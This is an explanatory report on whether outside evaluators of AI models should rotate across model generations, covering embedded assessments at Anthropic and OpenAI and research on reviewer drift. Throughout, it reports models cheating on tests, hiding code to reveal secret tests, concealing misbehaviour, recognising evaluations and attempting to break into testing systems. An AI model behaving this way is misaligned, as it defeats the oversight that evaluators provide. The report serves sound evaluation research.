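# Rotating external evaluators across successive AI model generations

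## What does rotating outside AI evaluators mean?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and several also let outsiders test them. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, others are businesses, and a few are government bodies. Rotation is the planned replacement of some or all of the people or organisations that evaluate a developer's models.

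The question comes up because the field is small and the same teams work with the same developers repeatedly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its list of publications, METR reviewed four successive risk reports by Anthropic and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model before release. Over roughly the same period, METR advised OpenAI on tests of its gpt-oss models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, and helped attack OpenAI's internal monitoring system to find weaknesses.

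### What evaluators examine and where the findings go

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams tested GPT-5's ability to work alone for long stretches, plan laboratory work, and mount cyberattacks. They also examined whether it deceived people or undermined oversight. The British government's institute, UK AISI, covers similar areas as well as effects on society, such as how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs.

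Some evaluators examine the company as well as its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should check a developer's safety claims against non-public evidence, including staff interviews and records of how the company made its decisions, because even an unreleased model can cause harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt at this. Participating companies shared their most capable internal models and private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically, regardless of when companies released models.

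Findings reach the public in two ways. One is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant. The evaluator can also publish its own report, usually after the developer has had a chance to remove confidential details. METR does this with its summaries of pre-release tests.

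For counting how long an evaluator has served, a model generation is a major new model from a developer together with the variants released around it. Evaluators often see several versions within one generation. For OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, they received early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) as well as the launch candidates.

Some misbehavior recurs across model generations, and cheating on tests is the plainest case. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the timer when asked to make a program run faster. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's finding that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor. In November 2026, several OpenAI generations later, the nonprofit research lab Transluce agreed to check how well OpenAI's internal tests catch reward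 hacking, so the company had evidently not solved the problem. There is reason to expect reward hacking to recur, because models learn partly by trial and error against an automatic grader. Joint research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behavior by AI models, found that as this training goes on, a model can increasingly favor what the grader rewards over what the user asked for.

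### The arrangements of late 2026

Until recently, most outside testing happened shortly before launch, on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose much too early in development for any final test to have caught it.

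The alternative is embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to it in September 2026. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks the passage containing that commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on September 12.

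Anthropic was the first company to give this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive it. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and they work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It compares the team to the resident examiners who work inside banks.

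Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's six people at Anthropic did the work of about two and a half full-time staff between August 12 and October 29, held around fifteen interviews and took no payment. Their work led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the company's rate of progress rather than any single model. Anthropic has also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

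OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations, which it set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their jobs differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has the most defined term. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will ask whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
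- METR plans two assessments. In the first it will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. The second, on which the two have a preliminary agreement, concerns the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
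- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. To Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this looks a lot like contract work.

Whether these count as employee-like access is disputed. Transluce says its own access does not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

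That last remark matters for rotation because the companies and evaluators are discussing long relationships, and METR already has one with both developers. The pilots, at six weeks or four months, are too short for an evaluator to lose a fresh perspective.

### Four things that could rotate

Suppose someone wanted to rotate the evaluators at OpenAI. They would first have to decide what to move.

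Rotation could mean replacing individual reviewers. Apollo, for example, might replace two of its six people before the next model and keep the same tests, files and management. Even this is a drastic change for a small team. In early 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring, so replacing that person would have meant replacing everyone on the job.

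Rotation could mean replacing the team lead and keeping the analysts. The lead usually has the most say in which findings open a report and which go into an appendix, and therefore in how serious a behavior must seem before a reviewer reports it as a concern (the flagging threshold). If the same person edits every report, bringing in new analysts every year might hardly change that threshold.

Rotation could also mean replacing the whole organisation, for example by having Transluce take over the work that Apollo does now. This changes nearly everything at once, including the test software, how the organisation tends to judge results, and whom its staff know. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Replacing one METR analyst with another would leave METR in the same shared centre.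 Gyges goes further and takes the disclosure as proof that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic.

The remaining option is to keep all the organisations but reassign each one to a developer whose models it has not been testing. No organisation leaves the field, so no expertise is lost. However, there are few organisations to reassign. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so moving it from one to the other would not give either company a new evaluator.

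### Rotation is not the same as picking someone else

Developers can already change their evaluators whenever they like. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that companies select the vendors that provide third-party AI assessments. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who come on site, though the stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there.

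A developer may change evaluators as part of a planned rotation or at its own discretion. In a planned rotation, the date or trigger for the change is fixed before anyone knows what the evaluator will find. A discretionary change may have a good reason, such as a need for expertise in biology, or it may happen because the last report was embarrassing. The two kinds of change look alike from outside. A fair test is whether the change would still have happened if the last report had been very positive.

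Who decides when an evaluator is replaced can affect the evaluator's work before any change takes place. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, sketches an evaluator who worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no invitation to the next evaluation, and who writes accordingly. A fixed term would remove some of that pressure, since a favorable report could not extend it, while a "rotation" controlled by the developer would increase the pressure. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favorable auditor.

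Adding an evaluator is a third case and should not be called rotation. If Anthropic's talks with Hugging Face succeed, METR will remain an evaluator.

### The dilemma in one example

Ana, an invented reviewer, has tested five generations of one developer's models. The first model rewrote a test file so that its broken code would pass, and Ana put this at the top of her report. The second and third models did it too. In her fifth report, she writes that the model "shows the test-tampering seen in earlier versions" and moves on to something new. That sentence is accurate, but a reader who has only the fifth report would not guess that the behavior was at the top of the first.

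Ben arrives to evaluate the fifth model, having seen none of the others. He finds the tampering in 6 of 100 runs and reports his alarm prominently. When the developer's board asks him whether things are getting better or worse, he does not know. Ana could have told them that the figure was 2 in 100 on the same tasks a year ago.

Ana may have become habituated, meaning that she reacts less to something after repeated exposure to it. She may also have used a rolling baseline, judging each model against the one before it instead of a fixed standard, so that a small rise each time never looks like much. A rolling baseline can be a deliberate and useful method. When Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July 2026, it compared the model with recent OpenAI models, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. A newcomer without access to the earlier results could not have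 made that comparison. The example of Ana and Ben shows only that the two risks are coherent, and we would need evidence to know how often real evaluators behave like either of them.

### Does any rule limit how long an evaluator may serve?

A tenure limit would be a rule such as "no one may lead the assessment of more than three generations from the same developer". The most obvious place for such a rule is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which sets conditions for independent evaluations. METR has used the AEF-1 checklist, and Transluce has promised to document its OpenAI pilot against it.

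The independence clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes from AEF-1 contain no such limit. Under section 2.2, the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist question covers staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. A reviewer evaluating a tenth consecutive model would have nothing to declare under these clauses if they held no shares and had no second job.

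Bak-Coleman's complaint about time is that the employment question covers only the present, so it misses a job that ended last month or a pending offer. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives the example of one of METR's evaluators at Anthropic, who was in talks about a job there while the form recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The example comes from METR's own disclosures, so the evaluator did not hide the talks. Long service is not among the five gaps he lists.

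The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter in September 2026 with more than a hundred signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions, on independence, variety of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation and access. None covers how long an evaluator should serve. The closest is a request that companies embed several organisations and let them publish where they disagree, which would have evaluators working at the same time rather than one after another.

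AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments, in September 2026. As Anthropic describes it, the Accord includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording would let a company keep the same partner indefinitely. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

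It is less certain whether the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and Illinois SB 315 address evaluator tenure, and only a clause-by-clause check could establish that they don't. The EU's AI Office has at least considered the related question of who is fit to evaluate. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. In the United States, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes California lawmakers who want mandatory AI audits and are still learning what the auditors do.

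A cooling-off period restricts when someone may change employers but, unlike a tenure limit, doesn't limit how many models a reviewer may assess while staying in the same job. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing jobs, in either direction, and OpenAI lists "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded assessment.

OpenAI told NPR in November that no standards exist yet for embedded work. The parties therefore agree on the length of service themselves: six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo, and "ongoing", in Amodei's word, for the evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

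## Does repeated exposure change what a reviewer reports?

Limiting how long evaluators serve makes sense only if long service changes how they judge. Ana, the invented reviewer, put test-tampering at the top of her first report and gave it half a sentence in her fifth. The two reports alone aren't enough to tell what changed.

### Three explanations for the same half-sentence

Ana may have habituated. She would still call the behavior tampering if asked, but she no longer thinks it deserves much space. Or her idea of tampering may have shifted, so that an ambiguous edit to a test file, which she would once have counted, now looks like ordinary debugging. Or she may have learned something, for example if the developer showed her that the model edits only a scratch copy of the tests and that the real ones run untouched. In that case she would be right to play the behavior down, and a newcomer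 who moved it back to the top would be wrong.

To find out which it is, someone could take transcripts that Ana judged in the first generation, remove anything that identifies them, and mix them in with new ones. For each transcript, she would say whether it shows tampering and whether it belongs in the report.

| What happened to Ana | Is it tampering? | Does it belong in the report? | What should restore her old answers |
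|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Yes, as before | Less often | A long break from the behavior |
| A shifted category | Less often, mainly in ambiguous cases | Less often | A return to the old mix of cases |
| Justified recalibration | Yes, as before | Less often, for a reason she can document | Evidence that the behavior does harm after all |

Habituation and recalibration produce the same answers to both questions, so telling them apart depends on the documented reason. Because people are good at finding reasons after the fact, the evidence should predate the change in Ana's reports and persuade someone who hasn't spent years with these models. Learning should also have narrow effects. Knowing about scratch copies is no reason for Ana to worry less about a model that lies about its results, and if she worried less about both, exposure would be the more likely cause.

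Some changes in what a reviewer reports have nothing to do with exposure. A reviewer who depends on a developer's money may judge its models more leniently while noticing the same problems. Tiredness can also affect judgments. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% late in the morning, so they raised more false alarms. The paper also identifies nine people in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, though all nine had passed the attention checks. A fair test of Ana would therefore spread the old transcripts over the working day.

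### What happens when blue dots become rare, or common

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on shifting categories. In the simplest, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colors ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout, and these students judged the last 200 dots just as they had judged the first 200. For the other group, the share of blue dots fell in steps from 50% to 6%, and by the end these students were calling colors blue that they had earlier called not blue. Nearly all the change was in the middle of the range, where the dots were neither clearly purple nor clearly blue.

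The effect was hard to suppress. Levari and colleagues told some students in advance that blue dots would become less common, and it made no difference. They asked others to stay consistent, which did not weaken the shift either. When they also offered $10 to the five most consistent participants, the shift was weaker but did not disappear.

In a later experiment that comes closer to a reviewer's work, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students began rejecting more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

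All of this concerns a problem that is becoming rarer. If models misbehave more with each generation, the relevant experiment is the one in which Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common. They divided 22 students between a steady series and one in which the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%. Students who saw the rise ended up rejecting some dots that they had accepted as blue at the start. The AI equivalent would be a reviewer who needs increasingly blatant cases before calling something cheating.

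That is thin support for such an important prediction. The evidence for the rising case comes from one session of colored dots with about half of those 22 students, and the researchers didn't test the rising case with ethics proposals or faces. The estimated shift was also about two-thirds the size of the one in the first experiment, although the margins of error overlap. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, borrowed the ethics-board design and had 138 students judge whether short descriptions of people showed mental illness. When clear cases became rare, the students' idea of mental illness widened a little. The study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the paper lists the rising case as important work still to do.

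The prediction also depends on whether the misbehavior is becoming more or less common. If a developer mostly stopped its models from cheating, the same experiments imply that a long-serving reviewer would begin to flag borderline cases she used to let pass. She might then report that nothing had improved. Changes in prevalence alone are a reason to expect leniency only towards behavior that is spreading.

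### People searching for rare things do the opposite

A larger body of research contradicts even that. Psychologists have long studied people who search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumor in a scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare than when they appeared about half the time, by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations. There was no reliable change in how well searchers could tell targets from everything else. People therefore report a thing more readily where it is common, which is reassuring in Ana's case.

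The direction of that effect is much more certain than its size, which is probably inflated. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

Feedback seems to explain much of why rarity makes people stricter in one kind of task and looser in another. A searcher who hears "correct" after nearly every "no" soon learns that targets are rare and starts to expect a no. The person judging dots gets no feedback, notices that she keeps answering "not blue", and may begin to suspect that her standard is off. In the combined data, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger drop in willingness to report.

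Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested this with 21 medical professionals and 25 novices in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Participants looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukemia or another blood cancer, which appeared first in half the images and then in a fifth. With feedback, both groups became less willing to report a blast cell once they were rare, and the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold moved measurably, so the widening that Levari and colleagues found did not appear. Lyu and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier work that the widening is the weaker and less consistent of the two effects. It is clearest when people have no clear standard, no feedback and no idea how common the thing is.

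One result suggests that a reviewer can also go wrong by failing to adjust. Some participants did the round with feedback first, ended it on a run of mostly normal cells, and then went straight to a round without feedback in which half the cells were blasts. They kept the cautious threshold they had learned, and it showed no sign of adjusting over 120 images. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also deals with persistent thresholds. Ana's threshold might stay the same while the models change. A threshold suited to a model that rarely cheats could be wrong for its successor, and comparing Ana's reviews with her earlier ones would not reveal the problem.

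### Colleagues who drift together

Evaluators work in teams, and a common safeguard is to have two people read the same material and check how often they agree. Behavioral psychologists found a weakness in this safeguard in the 1970s, when much of their data came from observers who watched people and counted defined behaviors. They used the term "observer drift" for a gradual change in how someone applies a definition. Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, Bias, and Complexity of Assessment*, discussed drift as one reason that agreement between observers can mislead. O'Leary and Kent (1973), in *Behavior Modification for Social Action*, were concerned with observers who work together and drift as a group. In this consensual drift, colleagues still agree with each other while they move away from the written definition.

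Two reviewers can keep agreeing with each other while their shared standard changes. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers read the same 100 transcripts from a first-generation model. Each flags 20 for tampering, and 18 of those are the same transcripts, so they agree on 96 of the 100. Over the next year they discuss the difficult cases and reach an unwritten understanding that tampering doesn't count if the model admits to it in its final message. They then read 100 transcripts from a new model that behaves exactly as the old one did. Each now flags 12, of which 10 are the same, so they again agree on 96. Their manager sees excellent reliability, and the public sees a 40% fall in tampering that is due entirely to the reviewers' new standard.

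An outsider who applied the written definition to the same transcripts would expose the gap. A new colleague trained by the two reviewers probably wouldn't, because she would learn the unwritten exception from them. Replacing team members one at a time could therefore leave this kind of drift in place.

Retesting Ana on old transcripts can show that her judgments have changed, but not that they were right in the first place. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates AI answers for helpfulness and always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person will give the same ratings months later and still be measuring the wrong thing.

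### Exam markers and the weather

Exam marking is a useful comparison because markers apply a written standard to long texts for days on end. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied people who marked schoolchildren's writing. Individual markers' severity varied from day to day, and many were measurably harsher or more lenient at the end of the marking period than at the start. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, studied a national writing test in England and also found that severity was unstable, but they found no significant drift across the markers as a whole.

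The two results are broadly compatible. Markers' severity changes over time, but not always in the same direction, so a board with hundreds of markers can expect many of the changes to cancel out. Boards can also correct for a marker's severity statistically. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people. In a group that small, a change in one influential person's severity could change the whole report, even if evaluators in general don't tend to become lenient.

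Unlike exam markers, who have to mark every script, reviewers also choose what to mention. The closest evidence on that choice comes from a study of how people talk about the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore et al., 2019) analysed Twitter posts across the United States. People posted more about unusual temperatures at first, but stopped remarking on them after a few years of similar weather. The mood of their posts did not recover in the same way, which suggests that people still disliked the weather they no longer thought worth mentioning.

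That is very close to the habituation row in the table, where judgment stays the same but reporting declines. It also gives a rough timescale of a few years, which is long enough for a developer to release several model generations. It is unknown whether habituation in an AI reviewer would depend on the years spent reviewing or the number of transcripts read. Someone who reads thousands of transcripts in a month might get used to cheating much faster than people get used to warm winters.

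### A direct test with hidden repeats

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) tested its own authors in roughly the way proposed above for Ana. The study was about the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as frequent in papers on language technology since 2019. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase, in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers they came from. They marked each use as annoying or legitimate, or said that they were unsure. The team later showed each reader 80 uses from early in the work again, under new labels.

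The readers mostly repeated their earlier judgments. One gave the same answer on 61 of the 80 repeats and the other on 67, and most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". If the readers had habituated, they should have dropped the "annoying" label more often than they added it. The first reader dropped it from four uses and added it to three others, which is nearly even. The second added it to two and dropped it from none, which leans slightly towards growing severity, but two cases are too few to mean much.

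This result is weak evidence against the idea that exposure always dulls a reviewer. The readers found roughly one use in ten annoying, so only a handful of the 80 repeats can have been labeled annoying the first time, and the test could easily have missed a moderate drift. The exercise was also short compared with years of evaluating models.

The study's other measurements suggest, if anything, that the reaction grows stronger with repetition (sensitization). The second reader found 5.6% of the recent uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Going by the blue-dot experiments, the rate should have fallen, because the second batch had a larger share of recent papers, where annoying uses are more common. The first reader's rate for recent papers was the same in both batches, but all four of the 2019 uses that annoyed this reader were in the second batch.

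The first reader also reported becoming more annoyed as the work went on, yet the overall rate of "annoying" labels did not rise steadily. People may be poor judges of their own drift, so a long-serving evaluator's own account of whether she has got used to seeing cheating is weak evidence.

Rotating reviewers can also change what gets reported. Zamaraeva and colleagues found far less agreement on what was annoying between the two readers than between one reader's first and second attempts. Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one reader, only 19 annoyed both. Swapping one reader for the other would have changed the list of complaints more than the passage of time did. Annoyance is a matter of taste, though, and reviewers with a written definition of tampering should agree more often than these two did.

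### How close is any of this to reading AI transcripts?

A reviewer who decides that a model was being deceptive rarely finds out whether she was right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents, points out that real security screeners also lack this feedback, since nobody would need a screener if the truth were already known. The lack of feedback makes transcript reading more like the blue dots study than like most search experiments. But experienced evaluators know roughly how often earlier models misbehaved, and Lyu and colleagues note that such knowledge can make people behave like searchers even without feedback. Lack of feedback and knowledge of past rates could therefore push the same reviewer in opposite directions.

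The vagueness of the category probably matters more. A reviewer can establish fairly definitely whether a model overwrote a test file by checking the file. Deciding whether a model manipulated a user, or subtly misrepresented its own work in a summary, is much more like deciding whether a bluish-purple dot is blue. If evaluators' standards do shift, the change should appear first in their judgments of borderline deception and manipulation. Counts of overwritten test files should be more stable, at least until a team starts making exceptions.

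The biggest difference between the dot experiment and evaluation work is pace. The students saw each dot for half a second and could not consult anything. Evaluators can reread a transcript, look up the definition and argue with a colleague, and a developer may challenge what they write. The extra time should protect them against shifts in snap judgment, though arguing with colleagues is also how consensual drift begins.

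The nearest evidence on judgments about AI output itself is a reanalysis by Ghafouri and colleagues of two collections of human ratings. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Verdicts about harm can evidently depend heavily on who is judging. But the reanalysis compared more consistent raters with less consistent ones, so it doesn't show whether anyone grew more lenient with experience.

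Almost all of these studies also measured how people label what they see. Only the Twitter study looked at what people choose to mention, and its subjects had no duty to mention anything. Ana's fifth report labeled the tampering correctly but gave it only half a sentence.

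## Have AI evaluators begun to treat recurring misbehavior as normal?

No published study has directly measured AI evaluators' thresholds for flagging misbehavior, for example by having reviewers at METR, Apollo Research or UK AISI judge old transcripts again after a year of working with newer models. The next best evidence is what the three organisations wrote each time a behavior recurred: how often they saw it, what they called it, which models they compared it with and what they thought should be done about it.

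### Who has tested which models

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, nine of which cover OpenAI models. METR partnered with developers on twelve of them. The other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. UK AISI's pre-release tests go back at least to November 2024, when it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how often the three organisations have returned to the same two developers, though it is probably incomplete because some testing never becomes public.

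| Evaluator | OpenAI models | Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude (2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two versions), Claude 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 5.5 |
| Apollo Research | o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.6 |
| UK AISI | o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |

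It is much harder to tell whether the same people returned. METR's suggested citation for its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report gives METR as the author. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which covers four models, does list individual authors, but one list can't show who came back. The clearest statement about returning testers is in the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI wrote there that the private teams that try to break its safeguards had worked with it "over the course of many launches" and that many build up their knowledge of attacks over time. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, because the teams don't have to start from scratch with every model.

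### Cheating on tasks

In its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR attributed reward hacking to "misalignment", on the grounds that the models knew they weren't supposed to do it.

That November, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. METR read them, judged that 14 were real cheating, and scored those as failures. Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 2 hours 42 minutes, or roughly 3 hours 48 minutes with the cheating counted as success. METR discussed the cheating well down the report, among possible errors in its estimate.

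METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. It was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

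Counting the cheating as success thus multiplied the estimate by about 1.4 in November 2025 and by more than 23 in June 2026. This doesn't mean the newer model cheated seventeen times as much, because a successful cheat could now add far more to the estimate. METR (2026) had enlarged its task set by a third in January and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. The 270-hour estimate is also beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

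UK AISI studied the problem with cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked sometimes broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

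| Report | Detected cheating | Wording | Comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2025 | 14 of 385 runs, about 4% | "genuine examples of cheating" | The same results with cheating counted as success | Runs scored as failures, overall conclusion unchanged |
| METR, June 2026 | No percentage, but the highest rate so far | "overt undesirable propensities" | Public models tested with the same setup | No reliable estimate of capability |
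| AISI, July 2026 | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs | "concerning for several reasons" | Five models with each other | Manual review of transcripts and a call for robust monitoring |

METR's comment on GPT-5.6 Sol sounds the most like acceptance of any in this record. METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehavior, and called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". It reasoned that since OpenAI had detected fairly obvious misconduct and told METR about it, OpenAI would probably detect something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

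AISI was not reassured by how familiar the behavior was. It noted that people had reported cheating in leading models more than a year earlier, and concluded that "robustly aligning it away may not be easy". It also highlighted its worst case, in which a model faced a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible and tried to break into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert.

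### Recognising the tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Early tests found few signs of such awareness. When Anthropic tested the final Claude Opus 4 in 2025, an automated check found remarks that possibly showed it in 5 of 414 transcripts. In the same simulated settings, Anthropic found 3 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 7 with Sonnet 3.7 and 18 with Sonnet 4. It concluded that these remarks were rare enough for the tests to remain informative.

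Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) also reported a low figure from an early check. On what it called a superficial look, models recognised a test and acted on it in under 1% of cases. Apollo had already started repairing its scenarios. In one, models were checking the size of a file that supposedly contained another AI model, and the file was far too small. Apollo changed the file sizes, and then had to make the dates believable as well.

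Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5, released that August, reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples and recognised a test of its alignment in 14%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 1%, because Apollo was now using a dedicated grader to read the model's reasoning and counting a single remark as awareness. Apollo said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than elsewhere. It also withdrew the system card's evidence that GPT-5 deceived less often when it recognised a test, because a closer analysis traced this pattern to differences between the scenarios.

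By early 2026, models' awareness of being tested was preventing evaluation work. Ivanov noted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't assess the model properly. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objects that this failure appeared as "a procedural footnote" when it should have been a major warning. The objection has force because readers can easily mistake a missing result for an uneventful one. But the missing result doesn't show that Apollo had become more tolerant of the behavior it saw, since Apollo reported that it could no longer make the judgment.

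Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. According to OpenAI's system card, in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, the model completely misunderstood what the test was for. The drop in mentions could therefore mean that the model was less aware of being tested, or that it was aware but didn't say so. OpenAI has described this difficulty in its own research, where some models reason so elaborately about what a test rewards that it is hard to tell whether they believe they are being tested.

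If anything, METR and AISI have become more insistent about the problem of test awareness. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended studying test awareness in more depth. The next month, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found that all four Claude models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. AISI therefore warned readers to be cautious about its finding that no model had sabotaged research unprompted.

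### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

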